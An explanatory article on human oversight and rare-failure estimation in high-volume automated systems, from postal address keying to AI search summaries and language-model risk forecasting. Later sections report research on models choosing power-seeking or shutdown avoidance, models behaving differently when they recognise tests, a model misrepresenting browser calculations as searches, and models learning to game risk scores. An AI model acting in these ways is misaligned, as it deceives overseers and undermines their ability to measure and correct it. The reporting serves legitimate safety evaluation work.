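# Human oversight of rare failures in high-volume automated systems

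## Where people check high-volume automated systems

Human oversight of an automated system means that people check some of its decisions and can correct or stop them. Organisations rely on it when a machine makes far more decisions than staff could make by hand and a small share of those decisions will be wrong. Mail sorting is an old and very large example. Sorting machines at the US Postal Service (USPS) read the address on each envelope, and since 1994 people at computer screens, often in another state, have read the addresses that the machines can't.

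The arrangement exists because sorting by hand is expensive. In a press release from the early 2000s, USPS put the cost of sorting 1,000 letters by hand at more than $55, against about $5 by machine. So when a machine cannot read an envelope, the plant sends a picture of it to a remote encoding centre, where an operator, or keyer, types in the address. A machine at the plant then puts the correct barcode on the envelope, and the letter rejoins the automated stream. The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, gave the keyers' average pace as 879 images an hour, about one every 4.1 seconds. Keyers take a test of speed and accuracy twice a week.

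People now do a much smaller share of this work. At one time USPS employed about 32,000 keyers, and in the late 1990s it had 55 centres. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports 19 billion keyed images for 1997, about 52 million a day, and 2 billion for 2015, about 5.5 million a day. By 2024 the one surviving centre, in Salt Lake City, had some 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The work has declined partly because people send fewer handwritten letters, but mainly because the machines have improved. They could read fewer than half of addresses in the 1990s and can now read about 99%. The remaining keyers handle the hard cases for the whole country from one building, which their manager described to the Tribune as a "single point of failure".

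Most high-volume systems that people check have the same parts as this one. The input here is the picture of the envelope, and the automated decision is the machine's reading of the address. Software of this kind usually attaches a confidence score, which estimates how likely the reading is to be right. If the score falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person. This hand-over is usually called escalation, a term that also covers passing a case from one person to a more senior one. In the last step, correction, the keyer's answer replaces the machine's. A card payment fits the same outline, with a purchase as the input and an approval or refusal as the decision.

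The arrangement is also weakest at the threshold, because keyers see only the low-scoring readings. If the software misreads a 7 as a 1 and gives that reading a high score, the letter goes to the wrong house and no keyer sees the envelope. The 99% figure is therefore the share of addresses that the machines can read, which may differ from the share they read correctly. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, by Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, measures how often the postal software returns any address code (the encode rate) separately from how often the code is wrong (the error rate). Lowering the threshold raises the encode rate but sends more letters to the wrong place.

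### Before the decision takes effect, or after

Prior review means that a person checks a case before the system's decision takes effect. Keying is an example, because the letter does not move on until someone has supplied the address. Only a check at this point can completely spare the affected person the error. But it has to be done case by case, and it delays the correct decisions in the queue along with the wrong ones. It also cannot help a letter that has already gone out because the system misread the address and gave that reading a high score.

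An audit checks a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. An auditor who finds a letter at the wrong house can at best send it on. But a random sample includes misreadings that scored high and so never reached keyers, which lets auditors estimate how often the software misreads addresses across all the mail. If they find that it keeps confusing two digits, engineers can fix the fault and prevent many later errors.

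Lawson and colleagues describe what such a sample requires. Their test used images from the live mail and did not follow letters to the door, but an audit needs the same method. They proposed collecting a million handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites that used the software. Coding images by hand is slow and costly, so people would work out the correct code for only 100,000 of them, picked at random, and testers would compare it with the software's. Two people could code the same image separately, with a third to settle any difference. To save time, the researchers also had the software fill in its own answer for a person to verify. That shortcut invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and an audit with that bias will undercount errors.

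An appeal is a check that begins when someone affected by a decision complains, as when a sender asks the postal service where a parcel has gone. Appeals can reach any case, whatever its confidence score, and reviewers spend no time on decisions that nobody disputes. Appeals repair harm, sometimes long after the event, but prevent it only if someone collects the complaints and looks for a pattern. They also depend on the affected person knowing that something went wrong, so someone who wasn't expecting a letter won't complain that it was lost.

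The law in some places guarantees this last kind of check. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions. They add that harm from algorithms tends to be small for each person but large in total, and that individual grievance procedures handle this kind of harm worst. A person who loses two dollars to a faulty system has little reason to spend an afternoon on an appeal, even if a million others have lost the same amount.

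### Approving, watching and reviewing results

People who write about oversight often classify it by the person's role. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a person as "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and "over the loop" if they set the system's objectives and review its overall results. A judge who consults a computer's risk score when deciding on bail is in the loop. An analyst working through a queue of fraud alerts is on the loop. A committee that approves a system for release and reads its periodic audits is over the loop.

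People who approve cases start to rubber-stamp them when they arrive too fast. Those who monitor a system that is nearly always right stop paying close attention, and frequent alerts wear them down. Reviewers of overall results find problems late, because the average can look good while some people are harmed. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining approval, monitoring and review according to what is at stake. For example, a lender might have a person approve every loan above a certain value, monitor the smaller ones for exceptions, and review the whole portfolio periodically.

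These labels are imprecise. A keyer settles every case in the queue, so is in the loop for those letters but not for the great majority, which the machines read unaided. An analyst on the loop may block a payment before it goes through, which is prior review, or reverse it the next day, which is repair. An organisation that reports having "a human in the loop" has not said what share of cases that person sees, or for how long. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a loan-servicing system that sends about 300 proposals a day to a human reviewer. If one person reviewed them all in an eight-hour shift, each would get 96 seconds, including proposals to freeze a customer's account.

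The scheme is even harder to apply to software agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. The same book says a person cannot approve every action an agent takes, and suggests requiring approval only for certain classes of action, along with a review queue and a record of what the agent did.

### The basic measures

Judging whether any of these checks works requires a few measures. Suppose a machine reads 10,000 letters in a day and gets 100 of the addresses wrong. It flags 400 readings for a keyer because their confidence scores are low. These round numbers are invented.

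| | Flagged for a keyer | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address read wrongly | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Address read correctly | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Volume is the number of uses or decisions in a stated period, here 10,000 letters a day. The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system does something wrong: 100 in 10,000, or 1% per letter. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a detector or a reviewer finds. The flags pick out 80 of the 100 errors, so their catch rate is 80%. (Statisticians call it sensitivity, and computer scientists call it recall.)

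A false alarm is a correct case that the system flags as an error, and there are 320 of them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real errors. Here it is 80 out of 400, or 20%, so four in five of the flagged letters a keyer sees have nothing wrong with them.

Prevalence is the share of examined cases that contain what the examiner is looking for, so it depends on which cases are examined. Among all the letters, 1% have a wrong reading. In the keyer's queue, the share is 20%, which is equal to the precision. In the unflagged pile, it is 20 in 9,600, or about 0.2%, so an auditor who drew 100 letters from that pile would find no errors about four times in five.

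Precision falls steeply as errors become rarer. If the machine misread only one letter in 100,000, and the system still caught 80% of errors and flagged the same proportion of correct readings, the keyers would receive about 4,000 flagged letters for every real error. This is because there would be far more correct letters for each misread one, and a small fraction of them would still be flagged.

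The harm rate is the share of uses that end in actual harm. It is lower than the failure rate because people catch many failures in time and others do not matter. Suppose the keyers correct all 80 flagged errors, and carriers or residents correct 15 of the other 20 before they cause harm. The remaining five errors do some damage, such as leaving a bill unpaid. The harm rate is then 5 in 10,000 letters, or 0.05%, which is a twentieth of the failure rate. A mailing of medicines or court summonses could have the same failure rate and a much higher harm rate.

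All of these rates need a unit. If a machine misreads one letter in 100,000, a household that receives 1,000 letters a year has about a 1% chance of at least one misread letter in that year. Both figures describe the same machine, and whoever publishes the rate can choose the one that looks better. Similarly, a keyer who gets one image in a hundred wrong makes nearly nine mistakes an hour at the average pace. The rate also depends on which uses are counted. In 2016 the Tribune reported that computers could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, so a single rate for "mail" would have depended on the mix of letters and packages that day.

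### The scale of AI services

Deciding where to put people has become pressing because AI services now make automated decisions for a large part of the world's population. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, reports 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, a gain of 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

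The units differ here too, so the two companies' figures are not directly comparable. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most of the weekly totals. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the Gemini figure as 1 billion users without stating a period. User counts also don't measure volume, since one person may send a single request in a week or several hundred. Tokens, which are fragments of words, are a closer measure. Rijo reports that the traffic reaching Google's models through other companies' software is nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier.

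If each of OpenAI's weekly users made just one request a week, a very low guess, and one request in 100,000 went wrong, there would be 12,000 failures a week. Reviewing every request in advance, at the keyers' pace of one every 4.1 seconds, would take about 34,000 people working full time, slightly more than the number of keyers USPS employed at its peak. The actual number would be higher, because a conversation takes much longer to read than an envelope.

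## How a small failure rate harms many people

The expected number of harms from an automated system is the product of three quantities:

expected harms = volume × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

Suppose a system makes 100 million decisions a day, roughly twice the number of envelope images that USPS keyers handled daily in 1997. Suppose also that it gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, and that one in ten of those errors hurts someone. The system then makes 10,000 errors a day, of which 1,000 do harm. That is one harmful error per 100,000 decisions, or 365,000 a year.

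Volume matters as much as reliability. If engineers halve the harm rate while use grows tenfold, the number of harms rises fivefold. If a system causes an average of about 1,000 harms a day and each decision succeeds or fails independently, the daily count will fall between about 940 and 1,060 on 19 days out of 20. But a single defect that affects many decisions at once can cause months' worth of harm in one afternoon.

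For a single user, the risk builds up with repeated use. Call the chance of harm in one use p. The chance of getting through one use unharmed is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n uses unharmed is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of at least one harm:

chance of at least one harm in n uses = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who uses the system ten times a day uses it 3,650 times a year. If each use has a one in 100,000 chance of harming that person, their chance of being harmed at least once is about 3.6% over a year and about 31% over ten years.

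Ten million such users would account for all 100 million daily decisions. In a year, about 358,000 of them would suffer at least one of the 365,000 harmful errors, so nearly every error would harm a different person. This assumes everyone faces the same risk. If the software keeps failing on certain surnames, for example, it would harm a smaller group of people repeatedly.

### Google's AI Overviews

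In 2024, Google began placing machine-written summaries called AI Overviews at the top of its search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to test them. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. The newspaper's article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, applied the remaining 9% error rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated that the summaries give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Nine percent of 5 trillion is 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour.

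The search volume is much more reliable than the other inputs. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* attributes the figure, which is a minimum, to internal Google data from 2025.

The 9% comes from SimpleQA, a set of test questions that OpenAI built for language models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote the questions. Each question had to have one short, indisputable answer, and a trainer could keep it only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. Choosing questions that models fail on tends to exaggerate the failure rate, and few people search for facts like who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, which is one of the questions. But SimpleQA is also easy in some ways for a system that can search the web. Wikipedia was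 a source for about 3,500 of the answers, and the trainers left out questions whose answers change over time or are open to dispute, which excludes much of what people ask about news, shopping and health. The 9% could therefore be too high or too low for ordinary searches.

Google raised the same objection. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes", that the benchmark contained incorrect information, and that it did not reflect what people search for. In a fuller statement to The Deep View, reported in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson added that Oumi had used one AI to grade another.

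The complaint about incorrect information is partly justified. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so up to a third of the apparent errors could come from the benchmark. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, skewed topics and repeated questions, and built a cleaner set of 1,000. The grading software can also make mistakes, though these could raise or lower the result. Oumi notes that the 91% is the share of overviews it could assess that contained the correct answer. An overview could presumably pass with a mistake elsewhere in it.

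The multiplication also assumes that every search produces an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half do, which gives 616 million wrong overviews a day. The best evidence from real traffic points to a lower share. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found overviews on about 18% of their searches.

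Google has expanded the feature since then, and the share depends heavily on what people ask. In December 2025, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, got overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries but only 8.1% of trending ones. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), which used different queries, reports 81% in the United States and 65% in Germany. Nobody outside Google seems to have measured what share of all searches worldwide return an overview.

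### Wrong answers and harmful ones

Even a correct count of wrong overviews would not show how many caused harm. One overview in Oumi's test gave the year Bob Marley's home became a museum as 1987 instead of 1986, an error that would matter to very few people. Other errors are easy to spot. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, Google showed an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper headline about it.

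Most readers do little checking, however. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. Some may have found their answer, and others may have recognised a mistake without clicking, but few can have caught an error by reading the cited page.

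A false overview can also do serious damage. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reported an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women, using manipulated overviews that presented him as a professional football player. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false overviews, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). These cases don't establish how often false overviews cause harm, because nobody knows how many others did no damage.

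Two later studies measured quality in other ways. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. They got overviews for 13.7% of the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with its cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, and contradicted 2.7%.

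An unsupported claim may still be true. Many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited social media pages, which the researchers had not collected. Some concerned weather forecasts that had changed before the researchers saved the page. If the missing social media pages supported every claim in those overviews, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

The failure rate in the study also depends on whether one counts claims or overviews. Only 11.0% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one, because an overview makes about 13 claims on average. The formula for repeated use gives a share of about 78%. The actual share is lower partly because the unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims.

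The most recent measurement concerns health, where errors are more likely to matter. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google and got overviews for 96.4% of them (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). A language model marked the overviews against criteria that physicians had written, and 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. One example is advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

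The failure rate for this one batch of overviews could be about 7% or about 22%, depending on which check is used. The higher figure is a closer measure of harm, but it comes from questions where physicians expected problems, and the researchers did not observe whether any patient followed the advice. The questions were also longer than typical searches.

None of these studies repeats Oumi's test on a representative sample of searches, and their error rates can't simply replace the 9%. The claim that wrong overviews are very numerous still holds. If only 18% of searches produced an overview and only 2% of overviews were wrong, a cautious figure, people would still see about 49 million wrong overviews a day. Nobody has measured how often a wrong overview does harm, but a rate of one in a thousand would mean 49,000 harms a day, and one in a million would mean 49.

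### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These widely quoted figures measure how many users show such signs, not how often ChatGPT fails. If those shares still held for the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026, they would come to 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. The two groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

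These prevalence estimates count people who may be at risk, not mistakes by ChatGPT. Many of these people would have been in distress whether or not they had used ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

Estimating how many of the people at risk are harmed requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly in these conversations in ordinary use, and how often a bad response leaves the person worse off. OpenAI published neither figure. It reported that an update had cut the rate of undesired responses in suicide and self-harm conversations by an estimated 65%, but did not give the original rate. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 63,000 of the 1.8 million people would still get a bad response each week, assuming one such conversation each. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the number would be 6,300.

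OpenAI did give an absolute score for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where 91% of the updated model's responses complied with the company's guidelines. OpenAI picked these conversations for their high chance of drawing a bad response, and it warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. Applying the other 9% to 1.8 million people, which gives 162,000 failures a week, would therefore repeat the mistake with SimpleQA.

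Even with a sample of ordinary conversations, people could disagree about what counts as a failure. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses on these subjects, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The prevalence estimates are also uncertain, because software that looks for something so rare raises many false alarms.

A weekly share is also a poor guide to the yearly share. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would stay at 0.15% of users. If every user had a fresh 0.15% chance each week, the formula for repeated use would give about 7.5% after 52 weeks. The true figure is presumably between these two, and it affects how many people an improvement could reach.

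### Gross and net harm

All the counts so far are gross counts, which include harms that would have happened without the system. Net harm is the number of harms with the system minus the number that the earlier system or human workers would have caused.

The system that makes 100 million decisions a day makes 1,000 harmful errors, which may be more or fewer than clerks would have made on the same decisions. If clerks had made one harmful error in 20,000 decisions, they would have made 5,000 a day, so the system prevents 4,000. If they had made one in a million, they would have made 100 a day, so the system adds 900.

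The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's test didn't compare the overviews with ordinary websites, which also contain errors. The available evidence mostly compares sources. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than the other results on the first page. But for health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of quality. Neither finding shows whether people would have reached better answers without the overview.

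SimpleQA offers a rough human baseline. Wei and colleagues had a trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grading software marked 94.4% of the answers correct, slightly more than the 91% for overviews. Only 13 of the 1,000 answers turned out to be the trainer's own mistakes, and the rest of the shortfall came from faulty questions or grading. Someone searching on a phone would probably do worse, because the trainer was paid, worked carefully, and answered only questions on which two earlier trainers had agreed.

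*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on how overviews affect browsing. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not increase users' reported satisfaction. Researchers could use the same method to measure directly whether people end up with more correct answers with or without overviews.

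People set a very high standard of reliability in some activities. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives rough estimates of how rarely people cause certain serious harms. Several of these estimates rely on guesses about the number of chances to fail.

| Activity | Harm | How often it happens | Assumed chances to fail | Implied harm rate per chance |
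|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | Traffic death | 1 per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Commercial flying | Fatal crash | A handful in 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion |
| Shooting in the US | Accidental death | 500 per 10 billion rounds sold | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million |
| Cosmetic surgery | Patient's death | 1 per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million |
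| Serving customers at McDonald's | Racial slur shouted at a customer | About 10 a year, at 70 million customers a day | 1 per customer | 1 in 2.5 billion |

The estimate that McDonald's staff shout slurs at customers ten times a year is a guess, which assumes that one incident makes the news and nine don't. McDonald's daily volume is close to 100 million. At one harmful error in 100,000, staff would shout slurs at 700 customers a day. Even if the true number of incidents is a thousand times the estimate, it would be about 27 a day.

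The last column is the least reliable part of the table. One commenter, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, because they can correct most of their mistakes with the next decision. If there is only one such decision per mile, the rate becomes one in 100 million. Deaths per mile or per flight are more reliable to compare, because they do not depend on a guess about the number of decisions.

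These rates also count only the harm that remains after road design, surgical procedures and other people have caught or softened many human errors. Alyssavance compares them with the accuracy of software that reads handwritten digits, about 99.9%, but that figure counts misread digits rather than deaths. A fair comparison would be between the human harm rate and a machine's harm rate with its own safeguards in place.

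The net harm also depends on whom the machine replaces. ArthurB argued that average drivers are too easy a standard for a driverless car, because the average includes people driving drunk, tired or texting. Another commenter, Douglas_Knight, replied that the cars should be compared with the drivers they actually replace. A driverless taxi may replace a professional driver who is probably sober, or, if it is cheap enough, a drunk person who would otherwise have driven home. Likewise, a wrong overview about a drug does more net harm to someone who would otherwise have called a pharmacist than to someone who would have guessed.

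## Estimating failures too rare to show up in tests

The number of people a system will harm depends on its failure rate, and the most direct way to estimate that rate is to run tests and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count will often be zero. A count of zero limits how high the failure rate could be, but it doesn't mean the rate is zero.

Call the failure rate p, and suppose that the result of one test doesn't affect the next. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible is conventionally the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

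(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three.

A system that passes 1,000 tests could still fail in 0.3% of uses. At 100 million decisions a day, that would be 300,000 daily failures. Supporting a claim that the system fails at most once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 tests if one of them fails.

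A system must fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 100,000 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure, while one that fails once in a million has a 74% chance. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

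### Software that must almost never fail

Two papers from 1993 showed how quickly this kind of testing becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

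Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

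The wait is much shorter when a system handles few inputs and testers can run it faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Chat assistants have some of this advantage, since developers can run many test conversations in parallel. But someone or something must also judge each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

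Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. The observer would therefore have to see a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of running for another billion.

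Other evidence is of limited help. If a company's last ten products all met a reliability target, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, which is far too weak to support a claim that a system fails only once in a billion hours. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. Developers who update a service every few weeks don't run any version long enough to do this.

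The rule of three also applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers. That distance is about 3 divided by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover it.

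Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just putting a limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In the email thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one engineer asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, the same mileage would take 14 years. But a fleet that large would already be in public use, so people would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was available. In the same thread, Strigini (2025) defended the original calculation and pointed out that it assumes the cars and the way people use them stay the same.

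### Asking the same question many times

These calculations use only whether each test passed or failed. Testers can learn more about a language model by repeating a question, because the model's output is partly random and may be right one time and wrong the next.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by repeating questions. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them, and come in 136 groups of four similar versions. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times.

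The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they got all 16 answers in a group right only 85.8% of the time on average. Small differences between models on single tries became large on full groups. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on full groups.

Testing a model once on each question cannot distinguish a model that always fails on 2% of questions from one that fails 2% of the time on every question. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors were spread evenly at random, it would have got all 16 tries right on about 70% of questions. It did so on 92.4%, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every try.

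The researchers kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, as with SimpleQA, so the 2% to 4% error rates are not estimates for ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of their questions correctly even after the researchers had removed those that people found hard.

Repeating a request can also expose dangerous answers that a single try misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

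Sampling on that scale takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the change. The correction, called importance sampling, weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes an answer 100 times as likely, each appearance counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method matched the estimates from large-scale sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

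### Forecasting failures from near misses

Even repeated sampling covers only the questions in the test set. A model in public use will receive many others, and the worst may be far more dangerous than any the testers tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst questions will be by studying the test questions that come closest to causing a failure.

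The researchers first measure each test question's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A question that never produced a failure in testing can still have a probability of one in a million. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests these points will often lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit a line to them and extend it to questions too rare to appear in the test set.

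As an invented example, suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line on the researchers' scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor. Here it halves, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one question in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who tried 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no failures, but should expect a set of 100,000 to include a question that causes a failure about one in every ten times it is asked.

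The same line gives the expected share of questions above any chosen level of risk. It also gives the chance of at least one failure when users ask n questions once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the main tests, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than tenfold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a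 curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the developer's instructions to the model and forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

These tests were easier than a real deployment in several ways. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. The largest simulated deployment had only 500,000 questions. The forecasts also assumed that deployment questions would come from the same source as the test questions, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail.

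Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined when the forecasts go wrong. For a forecast to be accurate, the line has to stay straight out to deployment scale, and the test set has to include the kinds of question that cause the worst failures. If only one question in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The forecast will then be too low because the test scores don't reflect the dangerous questions.

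They found such errors on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Using prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Real prompts are probably more varied than those in the original misuse tests, where a model wrote all the requests for a given substance from the same instructions.

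Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its riskiest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts. They trained only fairly small models, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

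Another approach is to search for severe failures in stages instead of extrapolating. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that produce the worst behaviour, and explore similar prompts to find worse behaviour still. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level of severity, and one in ten of those reaches the next, one in 100 of all prompts reaches the second level. After six such stages, the estimate is one in a million. The estimate applies only to the researchers' artificial prompts, and they caution against reading it as a failure rate in actual use.

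### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model will fail in actual use, developers need prompts from actual users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI uses past ChatGPT conversations to test a new model before release. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and use another model to grade it. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the rate after release, which they can then check against real traffic.

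Testing with replayed conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves better because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked a model to pick out tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Across several releases, the forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, although they were better for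 behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

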